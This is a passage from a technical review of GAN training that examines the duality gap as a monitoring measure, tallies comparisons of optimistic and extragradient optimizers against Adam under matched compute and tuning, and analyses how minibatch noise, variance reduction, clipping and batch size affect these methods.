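Computing the duality gap exactly is infeasible for deep networks because each term requires the global optimum of a non-convex function, a problem that *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes is NP-hard. Grnarova and colleagues instead start from copies of the current networks and train each copy against the other player for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data for training the GAN, finding the opponents and measuring the gap. Apart from sampling error, a limited search can only underestimate the gap, because it may miss the strongest opponent. Vanishing gradients can also leave the search stuck at its starting point, which can give a bad pair of networks a low estimate. For one failed GAN on a mixture of eight clusters, the estimate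 rose from 10.0 after 500 search steps to 12.3 after 2,000, although the ranking of the five settings compared did not change.

The duality gap does not always track image quality. On CIFAR-10, Grnarova and colleagues found that its correlation with FID was 0.93 for a GAN with spectral normalization, but only 0.32 without it. Sidheekh and colleagues trained clipped WGANs and compared the ordinary gap with a proximal version, which lets the discriminator adjust slightly when the generator changes.

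| Correlation with FID during training | Duality gap | Proximal duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| CelebA | 0.263 | 0.699 |

On the two harder datasets, images improved without the ordinary gap falling to match, as expected if training ends at good points that are not Nash equilibria. The proximal gap is a better guide to image quality because it does not penalize discriminators that a generator could exploit if they stayed fixed. Ignoring that weakness is harmless to someone who keeps only the generator, but not to someone training AI debaters, who would use the players themselves.

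*Generative Minimization Networks* (Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues, 2021) used the ordinary gap to compare training algorithms, including extragradient, on GANs learning a one-dimensional mixture of three normal distributions. Gradient descent-ascent and extragradient both failed to converge and missed some of the clusters. Consensus optimization learned all three, as did a new method that trains both players to reduce an estimate of the gap. The gap fell quickly to zero under the new method, partly because the method minimizes the quantity used to judge it. Every method used the same learning rate, so extragradient's failure may also reflect its tuning.

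On MNIST images, the average Inception Score was 8.58 for Adam, 8.80 for ExtraAdam and 9.27 for gap minimization. The eigenvalues showed that ordinary GANs rotated and ended at saddle points of the generator's loss, while gap minimization reached local Nash equilibria. The method that reached equilibria also produced the best images, which is evidence against the view that equilibrium is irrelevant to quality. But gap minimization trains temporary opponents for 5 to 25 steps before each update and adds an encoder that maps images back to noise. A GAN with an encoder but ordinary training scored 8.65, so the encoder explains little of the improvement, though the extra computation might explain more. Adam also ran at β1 = 0.9, a setting that GAN practitioners usually avoid.

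## How often they win when tuning and compute are matched

Many comparisons between Adam and the optimistic or extragradient optimizers are also weakened because the new method used extra computation or Adam ran with a poor β1, so a count of wins means little without the conditions of each comparison.

### Counting the comparisons

Seven papers published between 2017 and 2026 compare an optimistic or extragradient optimizer with Adam for training image GANs, and there may be others. Several tested more than one optimizer, dataset or architecture, so there are 19 comparisons in all. In the table below, the optimistic or extragradient optimizer wins if its score without weight averaging beats the best Adam baseline in the same experiment. Gaps smaller than 0.1 in Inception Score or 0.2 in FID count as ties.

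| Study | Adam baseline | Gradients per generator update, new optimizer against Adam | Score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | 5:1, β1 = 0.5, copied learning rate | 2 against 6 | Inception Score over 30 epochs | 1 of 1 |
| Gidel, Berard and colleagues | 1:1 and 5:1, β1 = 0.5, learning rate tuned for each method | 2 or 4 against 2 or 6 | Best Inception Score during training | 4 of 8 |
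| Mertikopoulos and colleagues | 1:1, β1 = 0 | 4 against 2 | Inception Score and FID curves | 1 of 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 5:1, tuned learning rate. ImageNet: 1:1, shared learning rates | 2 against 6, and 2 against 2 | Inception Score, plus FID on ImageNet | 2 of 2 |
| Chavdarova and colleagues | Alternating | Twice as many | Best FID during training | 2 of 4 |
| Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues | β1 = 0.9 | Twice as many | Average Inception Score | 1 of 1 |
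| Feng and colleagues | β1 varied, including negative values | Equal | FID after 10,000 steps on CelebA | 0 of 2 |

Optimistic and extragradient optimizers won 11 of the 19 comparisons. They tied in five, and Optimistic Adam clearly lost one, on the WGAN with clipped weights. In the other two, both from Feng and colleagues, Adam with a negative β1 did at least as well as the optimistic method. If Adam were limited to β1 values of zero or more, those two would also be wins, for a total of 13.

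The 19 comparisons are not independent, because Gidel and colleagues tested up to three new optimizers against the same baselines. Gidel's and Chavdarova's groups ran each method five times, while Daskalakis and colleagues ran each one 35 times in their main comparison.

Optimistic and extragradient optimizers seem to do better in the papers that propose them. In the four papers that proposed such a method for GANs, the new optimizers won 8 of 12 comparisons. In the other three, where they served as baselines or side experiments, they won 3 of 7. Researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones, which would produce a gap in this direction, but there are too few comparisons to establish that the gap is real.

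The published record probably overstates how often these optimizers win. A researcher who adds the optimistic correction to a working GAN and sees no improvement has little reason to write a paper about it. Nobody knows how many such attempts there were, so the published win rate of 11 of 19 is not an estimate of a practitioner's chance of benefiting.

The new optimizers won less often when they had no advantage in compute. They won 6 of the 12 comparisons in which they used no more gradients per generator update than the Adam baseline, and 5 of the other 7, in which they used twice as many. Of those 12 comparisons, 8 also included a separate learning-rate search for each method, and the new optimizers won 4 of them. Seven of the 8 come from Gidel and colleagues and 1 from Liu and colleagues. Nobody searched over Adam's β1 in any of the 8. Only Feng and colleagues did, and the new optimizer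 won neither of their comparisons, although their short CelebA runs mainly measured early progress.

### How the unit of cost changes the verdict

Gradient counts don't measure compute exactly, because the two players' gradients take different amounts of time. If a discriminator gradient takes r times as long as a generator gradient, then one generator update takes as long as 1 + r generator gradients under simultaneous or Optimistic Adam, 2 + 2r under ExtraAdam and 1 + 5r under 5:1 Adam. ExtraAdam therefore takes less time per generator update than 5:1 Adam whenever r is above 1/3, and a gradient penalty widens the gap by raising r.

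The next table shows how many generator updates each scheme completes in the time 5:1 Adam takes for 500,000.

| Scheme | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 5:1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| ExtraAdam | 750,000 | about 917,000 |
| Simultaneous Adam or Optimistic Adam | 1,500,000 | about 1,833,000 |

The way training is measured can therefore change which optimizer wins. On the DCGAN version of WGAN-GP, ExtraAdam ties with 5:1 Adam at equal numbers of generator updates but wins at equal wall-clock time. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found a lead at equal numbers of iterations, but it shrinks at equal numbers of gradient computations and may have vanished early in training.

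Training longer does not always help the optimizer that uses less compute. In the experiments of Chavdarova and colleagues, alternating Adam eventually diverged on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a longer run would not have improved its best score. A practitioner could instead have used the spare compute for a second run and kept the better generator. If scores are normally distributed across seeds with standard deviation σ, the better of two runs beats the average by about 0.56σ. For alternating Adam on CIFAR-10, that would lower the mean FID from 21.37 to about 20.5, so the extragradient version, which reached 18.49 in a single run, would still win with compute matched.

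Reporting the best score during training instead of the final score also affects the comparison. A run that reaches an FID of 17 and then collapses is still recorded as 17. This hides the failure that optimistic and extragradient methods are meant to prevent, so it understates their value to anyone who cannot evaluate every checkpoint.

Reporting the best score also favors optimizers whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose a run levels off and its FID then varies randomly around a fixed mean. The best of 50 independent evaluations will be about 2.25 standard deviations below that mean. If one optimizer's FID fluctuates by 1 point and another's by 0.3, the first gains about 2.3 points and the second about 0.7. A method that circles an equilibrium can therefore look almost as good as one that settles there. The actual gain is smaller because successive checkpoints are similar, but it still favors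 the less stable optimizer.

### What a larger tuning budget can erase

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) compared several GAN variants that differ mainly in their losses rather than their optimizers. They gave each variant a large hyperparameter search and repeated runs from different random seeds. With enough searching and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently outperformed the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. They concluded that many reported improvements could come from more computation and tuning rather than better algorithms.

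This result applies only partly to optimizers. Lucic and colleagues changed the loss, not the update rule, so their study is not evidence that Adam and Optimistic Adam would tie after an equal search. The warning about budgets still applies. If scores differ more between settings of one method than between methods, a researcher can make either method win by tuning it more.

A large search can also hide the advantage of an optimizer that is easier to tune. Gidel and colleagues valued ExtraAdam partly because it tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Suppose 30% of the settings in a search range work well for one optimizer and 10% for another, and both do equally well at their best. After five random trials, the chance of having found a good setting is 83% for the first and 41% for the second. After 30 trials, it is almost 100% and 96%. The first optimizer is therefore the better choice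 for a researcher who can run only a few trials, but the two would roughly tie after many. Comparisons should plot the best score against the number of trials to show both results.

### Similar wins for optimizers with no theory of games

General-purpose optimizers, which are designed to minimize a single loss and do not account for the opponent, also beat their baselines on small GANs. They should not produce similar wins if correcting rotation explains why optimistic and extragradient optimizers beat Adam.

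In *AdamL*, Xia and Massei (2023) compared the AdamL optimizer with two other variants of Adam on CIFAR-10, using the same small convolutional GAN and five runs per method. AdamL changes Adam's denominator according to how close the loss is to its lowest value. AdaBelief scales each step by how far the gradient departs from its running average, and EAdam adds a small constant to Adam's average of squared gradients at every step. AdaBelief and EAdam both used β1 = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0002. The ranges in the table are two standard deviations either side of the mean.

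| FID after 100 epochs | Clipped WGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| EAdam | 99.7 ± 12.5 | 74.6 ± 16.8 |
| AdaBelief | 82.2 ± 8.3 | 66.5 ± 11.8 |
| AdamL | 60.4 ± 7.4 | 67.0 ± 6.5 |

On a WGAN with weight clipping, AdamL reached in 20 epochs the FID that AdaBelief reached in 100. It lost this lead on WGAN-GP. Xia and Massei attribute the loss of the lead to the gradient penalty, because with it the lowest loss no longer indicates the best discriminator, so large steps at low loss become harmful.

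Gidel and colleagues found a similar pattern for ExtraAdam on the DCGAN architecture, where it led on the clipped WGAN and tied on WGAN-GP. AdamL shows the same pattern without correcting for the opponent's moves, so the clipped WGAN may simply be a setting in which standard optimizers do badly and many different changes help. ExtraAdam's lead there could also come from countering rotation, which the gradient penalty already partly damps in WGAN-GP.

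For the WGAN on CIFAR-10, Xia and Massei also ran a competing optimizer, AdaBelief, to learn the range of the discriminator's output, then used that range to scale AdamL's steps. On a dataset of anime faces, an automatic estimate of the range worked about as well.

HVAdam (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a direction that stays stable while gradients zigzag across a narrow valley in the loss, and takes larger steps along it. On a GAN with spectral normalization, it reached a mean FID of 12.72 ± 0.21 over five runs on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.01 ± 0.15 for Adam and 12.86 ± 0.08 for RMSProp. Its lead over RMSProp, which has no momentum, is smaller than the spread between its runs. Zhang and colleagues took the other optimizers' scores from an earlier reproduction study that searched hyperparameters more extensively, which makes the baselines stronger but means the conditions were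 not identical.

Neither paper's GAN comparison included an optimistic or extragradient optimizer, so the papers cannot show whether a general-purpose optimizer would match one. They do show that beating Adam or its relatives on a small GAN is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the win.

A general-purpose optimizer might also help GANs for reasons that overlap with game theory. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning*, argue that a running average of gradients is biased even when a network trains alone, because the weights have changed since the older gradients were computed. Their optimizer, SGDF, adjusts the balance between the average and the current gradient at every step. Relying fully on the current gradient removes momentum, as setting β1 to 0 does. In a GAN, this would also discard gradients computed against an outdated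 opponent, although the derivation does not involve an opponent.

### Game-specific optimizers from 2025 and 2026

Three recent optimizers for adversarial training have better reported FIDs than their baselines, but none of the GAN comparisons includes Optimistic Adam or ExtraAdam.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) used the largest GANs of the three. Its method treats the weights as a physical system and adds friction, with strength λ, and a coupling between the generator and discriminator, with strength β. Luo, Chen and Zhu tested it on StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for limited training data. They used the published settings for the baseline but tried nine combinations of λ and β on each dataset for their own method.

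| FID after seven days | Baseline | Median of nine settings | Best of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 3.37 | 3.14 | 2.91 |
| LSUN Cat, 256 pixels | 10.48 | 8.45 | 8.18 |
| Face photographs, 1,024 pixels | 7.81 | 6.57 | 5.46 |

This comparison is in some respects better than most of the earlier ones because it uses modern networks, equal training time and the score at the end of training. Across the three datasets, 25 of the 27 settings beat the baseline, so choosing the best of nine cannot explain the whole lead, though it does explain half of it on CIFAR-10, where the median setting improves FID by 0.23 and the best by 0.46. The published ranges, such as 2.91 ± 0.02 against 3.37 ± 0.24, show how much FID moved during the seventh day. They indicate steadier training but do not measure variation between seeds.

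The theory does not explain the result. Luo and colleagues prove that with enough friction, the speed of the weights decays exponentially. But in their model every force is proportional to speed, so the weights can come to rest anywhere, including far from an equilibrium. The algorithm also differs from the model. Writing g for each player's gradient of the shared loss, the printed update for the generator simplifies to

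θ ← θ − η(1 − λ)·g_θ + ηβ·g_φ

and the discriminator's update has the matching form. (For larger networks, the last term pairs each generator weight with the discriminator weight in the same position.) The friction has become a lower learning rate, and only 10% lower at λ = 0.1, the value that gave the best CIFAR-10 score.

On the θφ game, this update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + ηβ)² + η²(1 − λ)² per step. This factor exceeds one for every positive β, including all the values in the image experiments, so the pair spirals outward. The theorem would require λ above 2 on this game, and with λ that large, the printed update would reverse the direction of both players' gradient steps. Luo and colleagues plot their method converging on the Dirac-GAN, but that run presumably used a negative β or a different update. Finding out what improved the images would require running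 the same GAN with a slightly lower learning rate and no coupling.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025), in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, start from a correction that does remove rotation in small games. Let F again be the pair of gradients, each on the player's own loss, and let A be the antisymmetric part of its Jacobian, which produces the rotation. The update is

ω ← ω − η(I − τA)F(ω)

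where I is the identity matrix and τ sets the strength of the correction. Computing A exactly is too expensive for a large network, so their optimizer, LM-LRSGA, estimates its effect from a short history of changes in the weights and gradients. After 100 epochs, the version that smooths these estimates reached an FID of about 13 on MNIST, compared with 19 for Adam, and about 30 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 35.

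Their own ablation suggests that the correction contributed little. When they varied τ from 0 to 0.2 on MNIST, the lowest FID barely changed, even though the update as written is a plain gradient step at τ = 0. The lead over Adam therefore probably comes mostly from something else, such as poorly chosen Adam settings for this network. In the θφ game, at their preferred learning rate of 0.15, the correction makes θ and φ converge only if τ exceeds about 0.075. At τ = 0.002, the value in their stability analysis, it removes less than 3% of the outward growth. The ablation is stronger evidence than the game because the coupling in a real GAN has a different strength.

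The stability analysis compares the optimizers at two learning rates, 0.15 and 0.001, which Foglia and colleagues call fair because the first is best for LM-LRSGA and the second is best for Adam. At 0.15, Adam runs at 150 times its best rate and diverges, as one would expect. Adam's step size does not shrink in proportion to the gradient, so the same learning rate has a quite different effect in the two methods. LM-LRSGA is also more stable by their estimates at 0.001, but Adam counts as unstable there even though its losses were almost as smooth.

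In *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt Muon, an optimizer that has worked well for large language models. Muon treats each layer's averaged gradient as a matrix and replaces it with the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal 1, so that a few directions don't dominate the step. Zhai and colleagues add a step size that shrinks as gradients accumulate. The generator's step size depends on whichever player has accumulated more gradient, which slows the generator while the discriminator is still changing quickly. A second version, AdaSGDA-VR, also computes each minibatch's gradient at the previous weights to reduce noise.

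The comparison uses wall-clock time, which includes the time AdaSGDA-VR spends computing its additional gradients. When training a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, AdaSGDA-VR reached an FID of 66.9 after 70 minutes, compared with 75.9 for the version without noise reduction and 79.2 for Muon. It fell below 80 after 50 minutes, about 30% sooner than Muon. The learning rates of all the baselines were tuned, and six momentum values were tried for Muon.

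This comparison accounts for compute and tuning well, but its GANs were far from fully trained. The highest Inception Score was 2.69, whereas Gidel and colleagues reached about 6 with their smaller architecture, and FID was still falling quickly when the runs ended. The gradient penalty had a weight of 0.0001 instead of the usual 10, so it provided almost no damping. The timed results have no error bars and omit Adam. The convergence theorems assume that the discriminator's objective is strongly concave. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of a WGAN-GP.

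### Designing a fair trial

A fair trial would need at least two kinds of GAN, one with little damping, such as a clipped WGAN, and one like R3GAN, with penalties on real and generated images. It would compare simultaneous Adam, alternating Adam, Optimistic Adam, ExtraAdam and alternating Adam with Lookahead on each. Running both Optimistic Adam at β1 = 0.5 and its near-equivalent, simultaneous Adam at β1 = 0, would test the code and measure how much of any improvement comes from removing momentum.

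In a matched comparison, every optimizer would get the same number of random trials over the same ranges. The search should cover each player's learning rate, β1 from −0.5 to 0.9, β2, the update ratio and the strength of any penalty. Lookahead has two more settings to search in the same number of trials. Researchers would then rerun each optimizer's best settings with new seeds, since the winning score is partly luck. They would also publish the best score found after each number of trials, to show whether an optimizer is easier to tune even if its final score is no better.

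All runs should get the same time on the same hardware, and the curves should also show gradient calls. The main score would be the FID at a time fixed in advance, measured with and without an exponential average of the generator's weights. The results would also include the best score during training, for practitioners who save many checkpoints, and the share of runs that collapsed, for those who train unattended.

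Smaller differences between optimizers take more seeds to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each optimizer needs about 16(σ/d)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In the ResNet experiments by Gidel and colleagues, σ was about 0.6 FID points for Optimistic Adam and 5:1 Adam. Five seeds were enough to detect the 2.8-point gap they found. Detecting a gap of half a point, which is more plausible between well-tuned methods, would take about 23 seeds per optimizer.

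Running 40 search trials for each of five optimizers on two GANs takes 400 runs, and 23 final runs for each combination add another 230. Shorter search runs would reduce the compute needed, but they would favor optimizers that make fast early progress.

The GAN with strong penalties would be the more informative half of the trial. Advocates and skeptics both expect optimistic optimizers to beat simultaneous Adam when nothing else damps the rotation, but they disagree about whether any advantage remains with penalties, alternating updates and a well-chosen β1. None of the 19 comparisons tested an optimistic or extragradient optimizer under all three conditions.

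## Whether minibatch noise cancels the advantage

The results for the θφ game assume exact gradients. GAN training estimates each gradient from a minibatch, often of 64 or 128 images, so every gradient has some random error. If that error undoes the correction for rotation, it could explain why optimistic and extragradient optimizers have a smaller advantage in practice than in theory.

### Why noise does more damage in a game

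When a single network minimizes a loss, each step pulls the weights towards the minimum, reducing the squared distance in proportion to the step size η. Minibatch noise increases that distance in proportion to η², so the pull outweighs the noise when steps are small enough. In the θφ game, the gradient is at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium, so extragradient's inward pull comes entirely from its trial step and is also proportional to η². Smaller steps therefore reduce the pull and the effect of the noise in the same proportion.

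*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which minibatch noise makes extragradient diverge instead of converge. Each player has n weights, θ₁ to θₙ for one and φ₁ to φₙ for the other, and training example i contributes only θᵢφᵢ to the loss. Extragradient draws one minibatch for the trial step and an independent one for the update, each containing a fraction p of the examples.

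A pair of weights moves only if its example is in the update batch. If the trial batch contained it too, the pair takes a true extragradient step and moves inward. Otherwise it takes a plain gradient step and moves outward. With no penalty, one step multiplies the expected squared distance from the equilibrium by

1 + pη² − p²(2η² − η⁴)

With the full batch (p = 1) and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901. When each batch holds a tenth of the data, a pair has a 9% chance of an outward step and a 1% chance of an inward one. The factor becomes about 1.0008, and the squared distance grows about 3,000-fold over 10,000 steps. The method converges only if each batch holds at least slightly more than half the data, and lowering the learning rate barely changes that threshold. On a minimization problem split the same way, with loss (θᵢ² + φᵢ²)/2 for each example, gradient descent with the same batches and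 learning rate has a factor of 0.981.

The figure of 1.0008 understates the problem because the formula sums the gradients in a batch, so smaller batches also produce smaller steps. Rescaling the batch gradient to match the full gradient on average raises the factor to 1.09.

Deep GANs meet some of the example's assumptions:

- **Independent batches.** ExtraAdam does draw a new minibatch for its second gradient.
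- **Noise that grows with the weights.** This is plausible. Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022), in *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, note that in networks with more than two layers, the variance of the gradients grows polynomially as the weights grow.
- **Unbounded weights.** Clipped WGANs violate this for the discriminator. With bounds on both players, the weights would drift out to the boundary and circle there, although their average would still converge.
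- **Separate weights for each example.** Real networks violate this most clearly. All images share the same weights, so a trial step on one batch also says something about the gradient on the next.

ExtraAdam often beat Adam with ordinary minibatches, which it could not have done if the half-the-data threshold applied to real GANs. The example also has no damping, and adding a penalty of (ε/2)θᵢ² to the generator and the corresponding penalty to the discriminator restores convergence at p = 0.1 once ε exceeds about 0.04.

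### Noise that stays the same size

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, showed that extragradient can fail to converge even when the noise does not grow. They added random error of constant variance σ² to the generator's gradient in the θφ game. Extragradient then stays, on average, a positive distance from the equilibrium, no matter how small the variance or how the step sizes are scheduled.

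With a constant step size, their formula also gives the squared distance at which the weights settle. The table compares this value with those calculated the same way for other cases, taking σ² = 1.

| Problem and update | Average squared distance after settling |
|---|---|
| Minimizing θ²/2, gradient step 0.1 | 0.053 |
| Minimizing θ²/2, gradient step 0.01 | 0.005 |
| θφ game, extragradient, both steps 0.1 | 1.02 |
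| θφ game, extragradient, both steps 0.01 | 1.00 |
| θφ game, extragradient, trial step 0.1, update step 0.01 | 0.053 |
| θφ − φ²/2, simultaneous gradient, step 0.1 | 0.164 |
| θφ − φ²/2, extragradient, both steps 0.1 | 0.147 |

Cutting the step size tenfold helps gradient descent on the minimization problem but hardly changes extragradient's result in the game. The optimistic update settles at about the same distance from the solution as extragradient. Both still do better than simultaneous gradient steps, which spiral outward with or without noise.

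That advantage nearly disappears in the penalized game. Extragradient settles only about 10% closer to the equilibrium in squared distance, and it computes twice as many gradients. Once a penalty damps the rotation, noise largely determines how close either method can get. This would help explain ties between optimizers on well-regularized GANs.

### Variance-reduced extragradient

Chavdarova and colleagues' remedy, stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE), corrects each minibatch gradient with an occasional gradient over the whole dataset:

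1. Save a snapshot of both networks' weights and compute the full-data gradient μ there.
2. Draw a minibatch and compute its gradient twice, once at the current weights and once at the snapshot.
3. Subtract the snapshot's minibatch gradient from the current one and add μ. Use the result for the trial step.
4. Draw another minibatch, compute the corrected gradient at the trial point in the same way, and apply it from the original weights.
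5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a random number of iterations, on average about one pass over the data, and then take a new snapshot.

When the current weights are close to the snapshot, an unusual minibatch distorts the gradients at both points in nearly the same way, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the distortion. SVRE's correction does not bias the gradient. Each iteration computes four minibatch gradients instead of the one in ordinary training, and the snapshot adds another pass over the data, so SVRE requires about five times as much computation per pass.

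On a noisy version of the θφ game with 100 pairs of weights, stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE) and its variants converged, while alternating gradient steps and all the stochastic methods that Gidel and colleagues had compared on a bilinear game failed to converge. Chavdarova and colleagues proved that SVRE converges at a geometric rate in strongly monotone games, which do not include GANs.

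The image experiments used small networks on four datasets and deeper ResNets on two of them. The table gives the best FID for each method. SVRE used a constant learning rate without Adam. "Warm start" means SVRE continued from ExtraAdam's best checkpoint.

| Best FID | Alternating Adam | ExtraAdam | SVRE | SVRE, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DCGAN | – | 0.17 | 0.15 | – |
| CIFAR-10, small network | – | 37.20 | 39.20 | – |
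| SVHN, small network | – | 39.95 | 24.01 | – |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, small network | – | 89.40 | 75.60 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 21.70 | 18.65 | 23.56 | 16.77 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 5.66 | 5.14 | 4.81 | 4.88 |

SVRE run from scratch did clearly better than ExtraAdam on ImageNet and on SVHN with the small network, slightly better on SVHN with the ResNet, and worse on CIFAR-10 with both networks. On MNIST, the gap between the two was within the spread between seeds. SVRE needed about as many updates on MNIST as full-batch extragradient but far less computation, and it learned faster than ExtraAdam even when measured by the number of minibatch gradients computed.

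SVRE's main benefit was stability. Every ExtraAdam run with the ResNets eventually collapsed, while no SVRE run did. ExtraAdam also needed considerable tuning to reach its FID of 18.65 on CIFAR-10. At a 1:1 update ratio, its best FID was 24.91, slightly worse than SVRE's 23.56. A decaying learning rate lowered it to 20.70, and five discriminator updates per generator update lowered it to 18.65. All three ExtraAdam results used β1 = 0.

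The most striking results come from warm-started runs, which switched from ExtraAdam to SVRE at a checkpoint after which ExtraAdam diverged. With SVRE, FID kept improving, from 18.65 to 16.77 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.14 to 4.88 on SVHN. But the switch also replaced Adam with constant step sizes, and the CIFAR-10 runs all used one seed. No run made the same switch while keeping ordinary minibatch gradients, so the improvement cannot be attributed to lower noise alone.

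Combining SVRE with Adam worked poorly, probably because Adam's steps grow too large as variance reduction shrinks the gradients. Chavdarova and colleagues tried a modified Adam that limits this effect. It improved FID to 19.40 on SVHN with the small network but worsened it to 81.24 on ImageNet.

### Changing the trial step

Hsieh and colleagues' remedy makes the trial step larger than the update and requires no extra gradients. In the θφ game with constant noise, if the trial step stays at 0.1 and the update is cut to 0.01, the squared distance to the equilibrium settles at 0.053 instead of 1.02. The smaller update also slows convergence. Without noise, each step removes only about 0.2% of the squared distance instead of 1%. If the update shrinks fast enough relative to the trial step, the weights converge to the equilibrium itself.

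Hsieh and colleagues tested this remedy on two simple games and on a small GAN that learns a normal distribution. It helped, but they did not test it on images. Pethick and colleagues later combined Adam with a related method, which makes the update a fixed fraction of the trial step, and ran it on CIFAR-10. Its FID was 22.94, worse than the 18.23 for ordinary ExtraAdam. With Chavdarova and colleagues' Lookahead added to both, the related method scored 17.86 and ExtraAdam 15.88. Hsieh and colleagues' theorem uses a shrinking schedule rather than a fixed fraction, and Adam rescales both steps, but the result provides no evidence that the remedy works for image GANs.

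The optimizer can also use the same minibatch for both half-steps. In the game with separate weights for each example, every pair that moves then takes a true extragradient step. At η = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the factor on the squared distance falls from 1.0008 to 0.9990, so the method converges. Gidel and colleagues described this variant in an appendix. They reasoned that it would correct the oscillations better because the two gradients' errors would match, though it makes the second gradient a biased estimate.

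*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* develops the theory of the same-batch variant further. When both gradients in an update come from the same minibatch, the update approximates an implicit step on the game defined by that minibatch. An update that uses two different minibatches does not seem to approximate an implicit step on any game. On a bilinear game whose noise did not vanish at the solution, only the same-batch method avoided divergence.

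The GAN experiments were much less encouraging, and the paper calls their message "very vague". On a mixture of four normal distributions, same-batch extragradient and plain gradient steps performed almost identically. On Fashion-MNIST, ExtraAdam trained more slowly than Adam when each ExtraAdam iteration was counted as two, although this comparison used the networks' losses, which are a poor guide to image quality.

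### Clipping and larger batches

An average variance can obscure a few minibatches with very large gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues froze a WGAN-GP at its initial weights, measured the gradient error over 1,000 minibatches, and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. They found the same in StyleGAN2. To address this, they used gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit without changing its direction. They also tried clipping each coordinate separately.

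For WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, the best FID after 100,000 steps was 19.65 with clipping and 67.37 for simultaneous gradient steps without it, with learning rates tuned for both. Without clipping, StyleGAN2 produced only noise, with an FID of around 320. With clipping, it produced recognizable faces and reached an FID of 72.68, still much worse than with Adam.

Adam limits the damage from a single bad minibatch. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.9, even an enormous gradient can move a weight by only about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step, because the same gradient also enlarges the denominator of the update. Optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam have similar protection. This clipping therefore helps explain why Adam works better than plain gradient steps, but not why optimistic methods fail to beat Adam by more.

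Larger minibatches reduce noise directly. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan increased the batch size of a self-attention GAN on ImageNet from 256 to 2,048 in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN. The Inception Score rose from 52.52 to 76.85, and FID fell from 18.65 to 12.39. Chavdarova and colleagues contrast this with a large study of single networks, where batch size made only a marginal difference.

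Part of the improvement comes from more data, since the largest-batch run processed nearly six times as many images as the smallest-batch run. Brock and colleagues suggest that larger batches also help by covering more of the kinds of image in the dataset. However, the run with batches of 2,048 collapsed after 732,000 iterations, while those with smaller batches lasted the full million. This suggests that minibatch noise was not the main cause of collapse, because larger batches have less of it.

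### How much of the record noise explains

Minibatch noise is a good explanation for the gap between the theorems and GAN training. It removes the guarantee that the last iterate converges, and SVRE's stability suggests that noise contributes to ExtraAdam's late collapses. Noise may also explain some of the ties on GANs with penalties, where it could limit both kinds of update.

Minibatch noise does not explain most of the weak record, because it affects Adam too. In Chavdarova and colleagues' ResNet experiments, ExtraAdam still beat alternating Adam on both datasets with ordinary minibatches, although it used more computation per update. These two wins are not among the 19 comparisons counted earlier. Remedies aimed specifically at the trial step worked in small games but brought no clear improvement on images. Clipping and larger batches did improve images, but they also help ordinary optimizers,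 so they give little reason to switch to optimistic or extragradient ones.

A direct test would be to train Adam and ExtraAdam at several batch sizes, tuning both separately at each size, and measure whether ExtraAdam's lead grows as the noise falls. Liu and colleagues came close to this by comparing optimizers at three batch sizes, but their Adam baseline differed from Optimistic AdaGrad in more than optimism. For now, the better-supported explanation for the small leads is that penalties, alternating updates and a low β1 had already removed much of the rotation.

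## Where they were adopted, and why mostly not

If penalties, alternating updates and a low β1 already remove much of the rotation, a generator trained with all three should do well with ordinary Adam, and several leading generators do. Outside image generation, Optimistic Adam came into regular use in one branch of causal statistics.

### What leading generators use

The self-attention GAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN2 all used Adam, and R3GAN uses it with β1 = 0. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a much larger network with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately, also with β1 = 0 and with β2 = 0.9. The generator and discriminator update alternately, and the discriminator has approximate R1 and R2 penalties. The generator turns noise into an image in one pass, as in a GAN, but an additional loss keeps each output close to the noise it came from.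 With 673 million weights, it reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

Lin and colleagues also tried the optimistic optimizer and, in an appendix on training techniques, reported that it was "ineffective". They apparently combined it with penalties, alternating updates and a low β1, which none of the 19 comparisons counted earlier did. Researchers seldom publish null results like this one. However, the appendix gives no scores or settings for the trial, so a badly chosen learning rate could explain the result.

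An exponential average of the generator's weights did work for them. Once the averaged generator stopped improving, they copied its weights back into the generator being trained, and repeated this after every epoch. This resembles Lookahead applied to one player. For the largest one-step model, before they added guidance from an image classifier, FID fell from 5.88 at epoch 90 to 4.81 at epoch 110. They also lowered the learning rate in this phase, so copying the weights back does not account for all of the improvement.

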